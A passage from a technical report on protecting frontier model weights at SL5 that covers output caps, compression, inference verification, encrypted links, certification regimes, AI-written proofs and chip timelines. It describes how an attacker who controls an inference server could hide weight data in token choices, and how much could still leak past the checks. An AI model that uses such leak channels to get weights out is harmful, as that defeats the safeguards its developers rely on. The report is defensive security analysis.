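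Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the result. If 90% of the tokens are reasoning, the same link could support 160 agents. A review posted with *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes the related point that reasoning models do more computation for each token that reaches the user. A cap on output restricts models' useful work less as they think longer before answering.

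A public service can't run within the output limit in the SL4 example. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that inference providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centers. If 300 GB of that were output each day, the service would use up its yearly allowance in eight hours. A cap high enough to allow that output would let 2 TB of weights leave in about a week. Output limits still slow down a thief, and Rinberg writes that Anthropic has adopted them, but a public service would also need other defenses.

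### Compressing and checking the output

A developer can fit more useful output under the same cap by sending bare text out of the cluster and having a computer outside add the formatting. Commercial services that stream answers often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, as Cankaya and colleagues note. With that formatting included, only about 16 tokens a second would fit through the 3.2-kilobyte-per-second link.

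Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compress the text itself. Identical copies of a small language model run on both sides of the boundary and predict each next token. If the small model gives a token probability q, encoding the token takes about

−log₂ q bits

A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. After extra training on text about similar topics, the small model reduced chat responses to about a tenth of their uncompressed size, or roughly 1.7 bits per token. The SL4 link could then carry about 15,000 tokens a second instead of 800. But both copies of the model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because tiny rounding differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable.

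The same researchers tested a much more extreme method, in which a small model outside the boundary asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave the cluster. On problems that the small model had failed and a stronger model could solve, the method recovered 23 to 72 percent of the answers on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

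These results are less impressive than they sound, so the ordinary compression results are a better basis for planning. On several benchmarks, the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions as when the stronger model answered them. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it recovered 19 percent on its own and 23 percent with the stronger model's help. The stronger model also had the correct answer available when it replied, which it wouldn't have in real use.

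Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues instead checked the model's output for hidden weights. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then chooses one using random numbers generated from a known starting value, called a seed. An attacker who controls the server can hide data by choosing other tokens. To detect this, a separate, trusted server runs the same model with the same seed and looks for tokens that they wouldn't produce. Rounding differences sometimes change the choice between two close candidates, so an attacker can still hide a little data in those choices.

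On a 30-billion-parameter model, this check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent, while flagging fewer than 1 percent of honest outputs. In one example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The checking server can process a whole answer at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it token by token.

If the 0.5 percent figure held for a frontier model, a public service sending 300 GB a day could leak at most 1.5 GB of hidden data daily. Stealing 2 TB would take 3.7 years, or about four and a half months if the thief compressed the weights tenfold. This would make output limits much more useful for a public service, though not sufficient for SL5. The check works only for text that the trusted server can reproduce, so logs and research results need separate controls. The trusted server also holds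 another copy of the weights, which needs the same protection as the original.

### Encrypted links between sites

On the links that the SL5 draft allows between sites, data passes through two encryptors in turn at each end, each with its own key. The two encryptors come from different suppliers, a practice the NSA calls the "Rule of Two", so an attacker who finds a flaw in one product still sees only encrypted data.

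If each product had a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could exploit, the chance that both did would be 1 percent if the flaws were independent. But two suppliers may use the same chip, software library or source of random numbers, so the real figure could be much closer to 10 percent. A buyer therefore has to compare the products' components as well as their suppliers.

Extra encryptors also make a link less reliable, because it must stop if any of them fails. Each link has four encryptors, two at each end. If each encryptor works 99.9 percent of the time, the link will be down for about 35 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backups without weakening the rule that the link must stop when an encryptor fails.

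Their larger doubt is whether encryption is enough on long-distance links. They don't argue this in detail, but a long cable passes through places the developer can't guard, and an attacker can record its traffic for years, hoping to get the keys later. The draft therefore forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves at different sites. It also requires hardened or alarmed conduit for enclave traffic that leaves the secured area, even to a nearby building.

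### Training at several sites

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters at two sites, each with a full copy. In ordinary training, the sites combine their gradients after every step. At 2 bytes per parameter, each site sends 2 TB per step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is 200 GB/s in each direction, which would fill sixteen 100 Gb/s links.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes DiLoCo, a training method in which each site trains on its own and the sites combine results only occasionally, for example every 100 steps. The same two sites would then exchange an average of 2 gigabytes per second, which fits easily on one 100-gigabit link. That is still more than 600,000 times the SL4 output allowance of 3.2 kilobytes per second. At the allowed rate, a single 2-terabyte exchange would take 20 years.

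The draft's alternative is to carry encrypted drives between sites. One drive can hold 2 TB, so the delay matters more than the volume. With one exchange a day, each site would complete 8,640 steps before receiving the other's results, 86 times as many as in the DiLoCo example. The two copies of the model could become so different that combining them might lose much of what each had learned.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could exchange gradients daily during reinforcement learning, but they call the idea speculative. Reinforcement learning may tolerate the delay between exchanges better than other kinds of training, because a site can keep using slightly outdated weights to attempt tasks. The developer would have to test how much the delay reduces learning before building several smaller sites instead of one large one.

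RAND's rules would not permit even this arrangement. A storage device that leaves the isolated network may hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 20 GB for this model, and the total leaving may not exceed 50 GB a month. One 2 TB exchange would take 100 devices and 40 months. The only exception is for the HSM-like device, which nobody has built yet, so a developer that followed the rules would have to train each protected model at a single site.

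## High-assurance certification and its fit to AI data centers

Few developers could themselves test whether an encryptor, a data diode or an accelerator would withstand an attack by a state. Governments have the same difficulty with the equipment that protects their secrets, so they rely on certification, in which someone other than the seller examines a product or building and decides whether it passes. An SL5 developer could draw on several certification regimes, but none was designed for a cluster of accelerators.

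### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes a security target, which sets out the product's configuration, the threats it should resist and the assumptions behind it. The vendor then pays a licensed laboratory to check the product against that document. A government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

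| Level | Main evidence added | Attacker the tests assume |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests of the product against its documentation | Basic |
| EAL2 | An outline of the design and the vendor's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller testing and checks on how the vendor develops the product | Basic |
| EAL4 | The detailed design and source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A more structured, "semiformal" description of the design | Moderate |
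| EAL6 | A mathematical model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | A mathematical specification of the design, with proofs linking its levels | High |

A high evaluation assurance level (EAL) means there is strong evidence that a product meets the claims in its security target, but those claims can be modest. Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002 against requirements written for friendly users and only casual attempts to break in.

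Products near the top of the scale tend to be small or simple. The Dutch company Fox-IT earned EAL7 for a data diode, and chips for bank cards and passports often reach EAL5 or EAL6. INTEGRITY-178B, Green Hills Software's operating system kernel for aircraft, reached EAL6 in 2008, but the certificate covered only one version on one model of processor board. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017) cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for EAL6. At that rate, certifying the Linux kernel would cost more than $40 billion.

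The United States has largely given up the numbered levels. Its Common Criteria body, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), evaluates products against protection profiles, which set requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a VPN gateway. NIAP expects an evaluation to finish within six months, so vendors can get a certificate while the product is still current. However, the laboratory examines the design much less deeply than it would at EAL6.

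### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds keys.

- Level 1 requires approved algorithms and self-tests, but no special physical protection.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and the module must check each operator's role.
- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens a cover, and the module must check each operator's identity.
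- Level 4 requires tamper detection around the whole module, along with protection against abnormal voltage, abnormal temperature and deliberately induced faults.

An accredited laboratory tests the module, then NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. In 2024 vendors were waiting more than a year for this review. To reduce the backlog, the program began issuing interim certificates that last two years instead of the usual five. Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the encryptors on links between SL5 sites.

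Even validation at the top level doesn't cover everything a module does. The IBM 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4, under an earlier version of the standard. Bond and Clayton extracted its keys using commands in application software that the validation didn't cover.

### Certification for classified information

The NSA certifies Type 1 equipment for encrypting classified information. Its specialists work with the manufacturer from the design stage and examine the algorithms, how the device behaves after a fault, its stray emissions and how the factory handles it. Many of the criteria are secret and the NSA publishes no standard timetable, but development and certification usually take several years. A private AI developer generally can't buy this equipment without a government sponsor.

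Commercial Solutions for Classified, another NSA program, is meant to be faster. An agency combines two independent layers of encryption from a list of approved commercial products, follows one of the NSA's published designs, and registers the result. The products need other certificates first, including NIAP's, so delays in getting those also delay this program. The main designs cover links between sites, wireless networks, mobile devices and stored data, but not data inside a running accelerator. An AI developer could copy the two-layer design, as the SL5 draft does for links between sites, but it wouldn't get the NSA's approval by doing so.

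Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs the rooms and buildings where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. The owner needs a government sponsor and submits construction plans before work begins. A government official inspects the finished facility and decides whether to accredit it. The process has no standard published duration, since construction takes most of the time.

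Thiergart and colleagues apply much of ICD 705 to SL5 facilities. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a barrier without gaps, windows are forbidden except where safety codes require them, and no equipment may be wireless. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked in an approved container. A rack of accelerators can't run inside a safe, so a weight enclave would presumably have to meet the 5-minute limit. Every coolant pipe and power cable also has to pass through the barrier without weakening it, which is much harder in a liquid-cooled hall than in an office. They acknowledge in the draft that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additional rules for AI data centers.

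### The Orange Book and the canceled VAX kernel

In 1983, the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, to try to create a market for highly secure computers. The criteria ranked systems from D up to A1. For A1, a vendor had to write a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal specification of the design, and prove that the two were consistent. The vendor also had to search for covert channels (hidden paths that leak information) and protect the product on its way to customers.

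Only a handful of products reached A1, beginning with Honeywell's SCOMP in 1984. Government buyers mostly ordered systems rated C2, a far lower class, so vendors had little reason to seek a higher rating.

Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s developing an A1 security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel ran several virtual machines on one computer and controlled the flow of data between classification levels. Customers were already testing it when Digital canceled it in 1990, before it had earned a certificate. Digital expected too few sales, partly because US export controls restricted the foreign market. The kernel also did not support Ethernet, which had become a normal feature of computers during the kernel's development.

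The VAX kernel suggests that a product can lose its market during a long development and evaluation. It is weak evidence that A1 was technically out of reach, because the engineers had built a working system. An accelerator maker would also risk losing its market today, and its customers expect new hardware much more often.

### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core that isolates programs from one another and leaves jobs such as file storage to software outside it. In 2009, its Australian developers completed a proof that its C code meets its specification. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and a more detailed executable one, then proved that each version does only what the version above it allows:

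behaviors of C code ⊆ behaviors of executable specification ⊆ behaviors of abstract specification

If the abstract specification never lets a program write to another program's memory without permission, neither does the C code. Later proofs also covered confidentiality, except for leaks through timing.

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. According to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), its proof has about 200,000 lines, or about 23 per line of C, and people have to maintain the proof as the kernel changes.

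Published figures for the labor behind the proof differ. The developers reported about 20 person-years, and *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives about 22 for all the verification tasks. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, gives about 12 person-years and $350 per line, or roughly $3 million. Most of the difference probably comes from general proof tools, which took the developers about nine person-years and which other projects could reuse. The $350 per line is about a third of the rule-of-thumb price for EAL6, which provides less assurance than a proof of the code.

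*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* reports that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as large therefore takes 100 times the work. Splitting it into ten equal modules would take only ten times the work, plus the work of proving that the modules fit together. This favors building the host from small isolated parts. seL4 could separate the key service from the network drivers, for example, but a copy of Linux running in one of its compartments would have as many bugs as before.

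### Where the certificates fit an AI cluster

| Part of the cluster | Closest regime | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Common Criteria, up to EAL7 | Good; vendors have certified products |
| Key storage | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or 4 | Good for the module, but not for the policy that decides who gets a key |
| Links between sites | Type 1 or Commercial Solutions for Classified | Good technically; needs a government sponsor |
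| Building | ICD 705 | Partial; needs a sponsor and changes for cooling and power |
| Accelerator's root of trust | FIPS 140-3, or Common Criteria as used for smart-card chips | Plausible, because the circuit is small |
| Whole accelerator | None designed for it | No protection profile |
| Whole cluster | None designed for it | Certificates for the parts don't cover their interaction |

NVIDIA releases a new or improved data center GPU about once a year. If an evaluation starts when a GPU goes on sale and takes two years, a developer that uses the GPU for five years would spend the first two without a certificate, and by then two newer models might be available. The chip maker could shorten this gap by starting the evaluation during design. It could also keep the root of trust unchanged between generations, so that the laboratory would have to examine only the parts around it.

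Firmware changes more often than hardware. If a vendor releases an update every month and each review takes three months, the newest version never has a certificate. When an update fixes a known flaw, operators have to choose between certified firmware that still has the flaw and repaired firmware that nobody has reviewed. Certification bodies offer shorter reviews for minor changes, but a repair to the code that isolates memory is too significant to qualify.

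Certifying each part separately would also miss composition attacks, which exploit how the parts work together. Common Criteria has a method for combining evaluated products, but its packages only cover attackers with up to "enhanced-basic" ability, well short of a state. Smart-card makers reach higher levels with another method, which certifies one application on an already certified chip, but nobody has shown that it would work for 36,000 accelerators with their switches, network cards and controllers.

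The lack of a protection profile for accelerators may be the easiest gap to close, since writing one takes experts' time but no new technology. Profiles already exist for small security components and for general-purpose computers. One for accelerators could require the chip to deny the host access to its memory and to resist interposers. Without a profile, a US laboratory has no agreed list of tests to run on an accelerator, so buyers can only compare vendors' own descriptions of their security.

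### Standards written for AI data centers

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. The think tank found that the standards remain useful but rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI clusters. Many rely on security equipment to inspect traffic as it enters and leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, where there is no place to inspect it. The standards also cover checkpoints inadequately. These are complete, portable copies of the model that operators save so they can restart training from them.

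The foundation concluded that developers must either treat these sites as ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls. It recommends starting from the strictest general baseline in NIST SP 800-53 and adding an overlay, a set of changes and additions for a particular kind of system. The SL5 draft is such an overlay. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

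Operators can adopt an overlay much sooner than a new certification regime, because security staff and auditors already know the catalog. But an overlay specifies what an operator must do and doesn't show that the equipment withstands attack. An auditor can confirm that a rack has a tamper sensor without learning whether a specialist could get around it. SL5 therefore also needs laboratory tests in which specialists attack the hardware.

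In NIST's July draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) found a lack of established standards specifically for AI data centers. They compared AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST had already published a threat analysis and then an overlay. The draft provides only the threat analysis for AI, with basic recommendations such as confidential computing, hardware roots of trust and human approval for critical actions. It sets no security levels and leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff to a related project.

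Guo and Tomlinson point out that auditors traditionally examine a system at a single moment, which suits AI poorly because models and storage change constantly. They recommend keeping continuous automated records. These records would help with the problem of changing firmware, provided an intruder can't edit them.

Compliance would be voluntary for private companies. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the final version could enter government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026. The draft is useful groundwork for SL5, but a developer couldn't design a facility from it.

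### Companies that certify their own facilities

Under ICD 705, a government official accredits the facility, while under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits it. The draft also replaces government security clearances with the company's five-tier vetting system.

One practical reason for this is that a developer without a classified contract usually can't get government accreditation, and waiting for it could delay the project. The company's security chief also knows the systems better than a visiting inspector. Going through a detailed checklist before opening a building will catch mistakes such as an unshielded cable duct.

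However, it is weak evidence for anyone outside the company, because the person signing works for an organization that loses money every day the cluster stands idle. The draft also lets the company set many of its own thresholds, such as how much of the flagged incoming data its staff review. Two companies could therefore both meet the standard with very different protection.

Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, the vendor pays the laboratory, which is also a conflict of interest, but a government body decides whether to issue the certificate. An SL5 scheme could copy this arrangement before any agency is ready to run it in full. The standard would set the important numbers, an outside laboratory would attack the equipment, and someone with no stake in when the data center opens could refuse certification. These outsiders would also need access to the company's internal systems; otherwise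 the company could dispute their findings, as Anthropic disputed RAND's.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI has made formal proofs much cheaper, so the cost of seL4's proof is no longer a good reason to expect that most software on an AI host will never have one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

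The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes. Each test enters a library at a particular point. Claude proved that for 239 of these entry points, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and Claude fixed bugs along the way.

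The proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. For example, an encryption library could satisfy such a proof and still send out its key. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. They don't cover code that no test reaches, and they don't rule out functions that run without crashing but return the wrong answer.

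Most AI servers use x86 or Arm processors, so proofs about RISC-V code apply more directly to the small RISC-V control processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs. Work on x86 has started. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 Linux program, including the standard C library compiled into it.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) offer a closer comparison with seL4 in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. That would be about seven months of labor if both had worked every day. xv6 includes a file system and runs on several processor cores, and its designers hadn't planned for verification. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, around 240 for each line of xv6. The project exposed 11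 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model.

The xv6 proof shows that a program can't corrupt the kernel's memory, but it doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, which is an important gap for protecting weights. seL4's proofs do rule out such leaks, except through timing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did much of the planning for the xv6 proof themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

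Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that AI-written nonsense matters less in proofs than in most other work, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. But the checker can't show that the theorem is the one people needed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the limits of the xv6 theorem support their argument.

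Bugs also turn up in code that a proof doesn't cover. A programmer writing at kirancodes.me ran more than 105 million fuzz tests on a file-compression library verified in the Lean proof assistant. The most serious flaw was a buffer overflow in the support code that Lean programs need to run, which the library's proofs didn't cover. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, which promotes its cryptographic code as formally verified. A buyer should therefore ask for the exact theorem and a list of its assumptions.

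AI-written proofs could help certify firmware that changes every month, though they do little for the parts of certification that involve drilling into enclosures, measuring emissions or inspecting walls. The xv6 proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, and attestation already measures the bytes that a machine loads. A key service could release weights only to machines whose firmware has passed both the proof check and attestation, and agents could repair the proof after each update. Human evaluators would then review the theorem and the hardware model, which change less often, and leave the millions of lines of proof to the proof checker.

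## How long security hardware takes and when work must start

Memory encryption has to be built into a chip before it leaves the factory, unlike a proof, which AI agents can repair after a firmware update. An SL5 developer therefore needs the chip maker's help years before the chips arrive. The history of earlier security features shows roughly how many years.

### How long five earlier features took

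The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small component that holds a PC's keys and records which software the PC has started. The table compares it with four other hardware security features.

| Feature | First public research or specification | First product | Wide use | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | 2001 | About 2002 | 2016, when Microsoft began requiring it in new Windows PCs | Few programs used it, so few buyers asked for it |
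| Intel SGX | 2013 | 2015 | 2021, in mainstream server chips | Programs needed rewriting; the chip protected too little memory |
| AMD's encrypted virtual machines | 2016 | 2017 | 2020, in a major cloud service | Linux support; redesigns to close security gaps |
| Arm memory tagging | 2018 | 2023, as an option on a phone | 2025, on by default in the iPhone 17 | Chip and phone makers had to adopt it |
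| CHERI | 2010 | First microcontroller samples in 2026 | None | Research, then software and lack of buyers |

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) was cheap and worked early on, but for years few programs besides Windows' disk encryption used the ones in business laptops. It became widely adopted when Microsoft required it in new PCs.

SGX required developers to split each program into a protected and an unprotected part, and its first version protected too little memory for most server work. Intel's mainstream server chips later protected far more memory, but Intel dropped SGX from new PC processors around the same time.

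AMD's first version spread fastest, largely because it encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, so the programs inside run unchanged. Its successor, SEV-SNP, also stops the host from tampering with that memory. SEV-SNP shipped in 2021, but the standard Linux kernel couldn't host virtual machines that used it until September 2024. Cloud companies that wanted it sooner had to maintain their own modified software.

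A new accelerator feature would probably follow AMD's path more closely than the TPM's. A few companies buy most accelerators, and the chip maker writes the driver, so one agreement could cover both hardware and software. NVIDIA announced its confidential mode in 2022 and shipped it the next year. For planning, the four to eight years that AMD, Arm and Intel needed are a better guide than CHERI's 16 years.

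Even that range may be optimistic, because the table leaves out features that were later abandoned. Intel announced MPX, which checked pointer bounds in hardware, in 2013 and shipped it two years later. It was slow and awkward to use, and Linux dropped support for it in 2020. The starting dates also make Intel and AMD look faster than they were, because their engineers worked in private before publishing anything. CHERI looks slow partly because its research was public from the beginning.

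### CHERI and the UK's attempt to speed it up

The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began CHERI in 2010 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA provided more than $30 million, according to *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. Arm joined in 2014, according to Watson (2024), one of the project's leaders.

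In 2019 the UK government launched Digital Security by Design to bring the technology to market. UKRI, the public agency that ran the program, gives the program's budget on its page *Digital security by design* as £70 million, later raised by £13.5 million. The page also counts £270 million from industry, though not all of that was spent on the program's projects. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) puts the industry total at £238 million, of which nearly £132 million was companies' related research outside the funded work.

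The program's main product was Morello, Arm's prototype processor. In October 2019, Light Blue Touchpaper (2019) reported that boards would be available from 2021, and the first shipped in January 2022. SRI's *The new CHERI-enabled Morello boards* describes this as "on schedule", but UKRI had pushed the schedule back nine months because of the pandemic. Arm took more than two years from announcement to delivery, even though it based Morello on an existing processor core.

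Digital Security by Design also paid for two boards that imitate small CHERI processors, six industrial demonstrations and more than 31 software tools, and its projects produced 209 publications. But no commercial product used the technology when the evaluation appeared, and the program missed its target of having 200 companies assess Morello favorably. The evaluators had no comparison group and relied heavily on interviews with people who ran or took part in the program. Their report is good evidence of what the program produced, but it can't show how much CHERI would have progressed without the program.

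CHERI spent most of its first nine years in research and much of the next three in chip design. Since 2022, a lack of software and buyers has held it back. UKRI describes a deadlock in which hardware makers won't build chips that have no software, programmers won't write for chips that don't exist, and customers don't know to ask for either. The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard design that phone makers would adopt. UKRI now considers that unlikely in the medium term, because nobody will pay to update so much phone software without demand from a major supplier.

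Small RISC-V chips became the new route to CHERI hardware. Microsoft announced its CHERIoT-Ibex core in September 2022, and the first finished chips based on it came back from the factory in early 2026, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by a co-founder of the company that makes them. Getting from an existing core to a finished 250-megahertz microcontroller therefore took about three and a half years. The UK evaluation had expected three companies to offer CHERI processors in 2025.

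Buyers still face much the same problems. *CHERI Adoption Study* (Finney, 2026) puts the supply of chips first in an interim list of five obstacles, and specifically mentions chips that can run Linux. A later government-funded program looked for customers in seven sectors. It examined 25 high-risk subsystems, shortlisted six near-term uses, and separated "tech-ready" opportunities from "deployment-ready" ones (Ravishankar, 2026, *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*). An SL5 plan for this decade shouldn't depend on CHERI servers, since even the makers of CHERI microcontrollers are only now looking for their first large customers.

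### From a customer's request to a running chip

A chip maker decides early what an accelerator will contain, and each later stage leaves less room for changes. The durations below are planning assumptions for a large accelerator, and actual projects vary.

| Stage | Assumed duration | What a customer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 9 months | Nearly everything, including memory encryption and control over memory access |
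| Detailed design and verification | 15 months | Small additions; large ones delay the chip |
| Manufacture of the first chips, after tape-out | 5 months | Firmware and drivers |
| Testing, corrections and start of volume production | 7 months | Firmware, drivers and small wiring fixes |
| Installation in a cluster | 6 months | Firmware, drivers, enclosures and network equipment |

At tape-out, the chip maker sends the final layout to the factory, which makes the masks that print the circuits. Processing an advanced wafer then takes hundreds of steps over three months or more, and packaging the chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes further weeks. NVIDIA's chief executive said in August 2025 that Rubin's chips had taped out, and the company scheduled deliveries for the second half of 2026. That timing is consistent with this report's assumption of one year between tape-out and volume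 production.

Engineers can correct some errors after tape-out by changing a few masks. NVIDIA did this with Blackwell in 2024, when too many chips were coming out defective. Adding memory encryption is a much bigger change, because the designers would have to rearrange the chip to fit the encryption engines and then verify it again.

A late request can miss two generations of chips. Suppose a company releases a new accelerator every year and one tapes out in December 2026. The next one tapes out in December 2027, but its architecture stage ended in September 2026. A request sent in January 2027 therefore has to wait for the accelerator that tapes out in December 2028 and reaches customers in volume a year later. The company can release a chip every year, even though each takes longer than that to develop, because several design teams work in parallel.

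Thiergart and colleagues conclude that AI developers should send chip makers their security requirements during the architecture stage and write them into purchase contracts. They also warn that a developer can't gain influence over a chip maker's plans once they are set.

Some protections can be added without a new chip. Ascend-CC changed the firmware and drivers on an accelerator already in use so that the host no longer had to be trusted. If a current accelerator has the right locks and encryption circuits, its maker could do something similar in months. An AI developer should check whether its accelerators have these features before asking for new hardware.

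### What the forecasts assume

RAND wrote in its 2024 report that developing, implementing and deploying the critical measures for SL5 "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". People often cite the report for the claim that SL5 is five years away, but RAND gave the figure only as an example, without a breakdown, and it covers deployment as well as research. RAND also doubted that the work would happen unless someone asked for it, so the five years didn't necessarily start in 2024.

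The estimate changed as others repeated it. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk based on RAND's interim report, Jeffrey Ladish said some of the necessary R&D might take as long as five years. That makes five years the upper limit for research alone. Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research and had worked on security at Anthropic, said he didn't know enough to judge the figure and hoped a good roadmap could shorten the time. He also thought the problem required no new fundamental science.

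| Forecast | Time | What would exist at the end | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Perhaps five years | Deployed defenses against the strongest states | Someone commissions the work |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years | Tools for raising security quickly | The White House coordinates many agencies |
| SL5 Task Force, 2026 | Ready by 2028/2029, plus up to six months to activate | The ability to switch to SL5 | Suitable accelerators arrive in time |

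Nevo's sprint is much shorter than RAND's estimate, but its target is an earlier stage of development. Nevo wants government-funded hardware research to reach at least technology readiness level 5, which means engineers have tested components in realistic conditions. They must still build a full prototype and integrate the component into a commercial chip. A successful sprint could therefore end just as a chip maker begins the two years of design.

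The SL5 Task Force worked from a date by which developers might need SL5. Its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might build its successor within one to two years. If the second forecast is right, SL5 would be late even if it were ready in 2028. The Task Force thinks that, on the current path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5. It gives the activation time as three to six months on its website and six months in the draft, and it hasn't published a test of either figure.

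### A schedule worked backward from the end of 2029

Suppose a developer wants a cluster of new accelerators running at SL5 by the end of December 2029. With the durations above and six months for activation, the schedule looks like this:

| Date | Milestone | Time until the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chip maker has the requirements and starts on the architecture | 24 months |
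| December 2027 | Tape-out | 12 months |
| December 2028 | Volume deliveries begin | 6 months |
| June 2029 | Cluster is installed and tested, and the developer decides to activate SL5 | 6 months |
| December 2029 | Cluster runs at SL5 | |

The starting date passed a year ago. If the chip maker started in December 2026, the cluster would be ready in June 2030 and running at SL5 in December 2030. The developer could recover some of that year by vetting staff and adapting software while the factory makes the chips. But the schedule leaves no time for a second set of masks, certification, or any delay if a laboratory extracts the weights from the first sample.

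Construction runs alongside chip development. If planning and building a secure facility takes two years, work has to start now for the building to be ready when deliveries begin in December 2028. Using an existing building can be much faster. In 2024, xAI set up its first Colossus cluster in an existing factory building in Memphis in 122 days. But an SL5 facility needs an unbroken secure barrier around the cluster, which is hard to add to a building designed for another purpose.

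Research could delay the start further. Nobody knows yet whether checking task sequences will work for training and interpretability. If the method needs new circuits, researchers must find that out before the architecture stage ends, or the circuits will be delayed by another hardware generation.

### The argument for preparing without deploying

The case that Nevo and the Task Force make for optionality rests on five premises:

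1. A future model may be so valuable that a leading state makes stealing it a top priority.
2. Its developer will recognize this too late to build the defenses from scratch.
3. Some of the defenses take years, even with plenty of money.
4. Preparing them costs far less than running everything at SL5 from now on.
5. A prepared developer can switch to SL5 within about six months.

If all five hold, a developer should start the slow work now and put off the measures that most disrupt research.

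The premise about valuable models is plausible for a system that automates AI research, though it fails if someone publishes an equally capable model. The warning would also probably come too late, because even two years' notice is only half of the four years in the schedule above.

New accelerators take years to develop, but many other defenses probably do not. A developer can buy data diodes, hire guards and set up an isolated network much faster. The argument for starting early is therefore strongest for features that must be built into the chip.

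Cost is a good reason to prepare without deploying. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed how rough the guess was. Writing requirements and building prototypes should cost far less. Keeping the option to deploy still costs money, though, because encryption engines take up space on every chip even when switched off, and other customers may not want to pay for them.

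The least tested premise is that the switch can be made in six months. In that time, researchers would have to move to an isolated network, use only signed code near the weights and work under much stricter supervision. A pilot facility could test the switch with one small team.

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Let C be the cost of preparing now and H the harm from a theft that SL5 would prevent. Let p be the chance that the early start leads to that result. Preparing is worthwhile if

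p × H > C

The chance p is smaller than the chance that a developer will someday need SL5. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the need arises before a delayed program would finish, a 50 percent chance that the developer then activates SL5, and a 50 percent chance that the defenses hold. Multiplying these gives p = 10 percent. If preparation cost $2 billion, the harm it could prevent would have to exceed $20 billion for it to be worthwhile.

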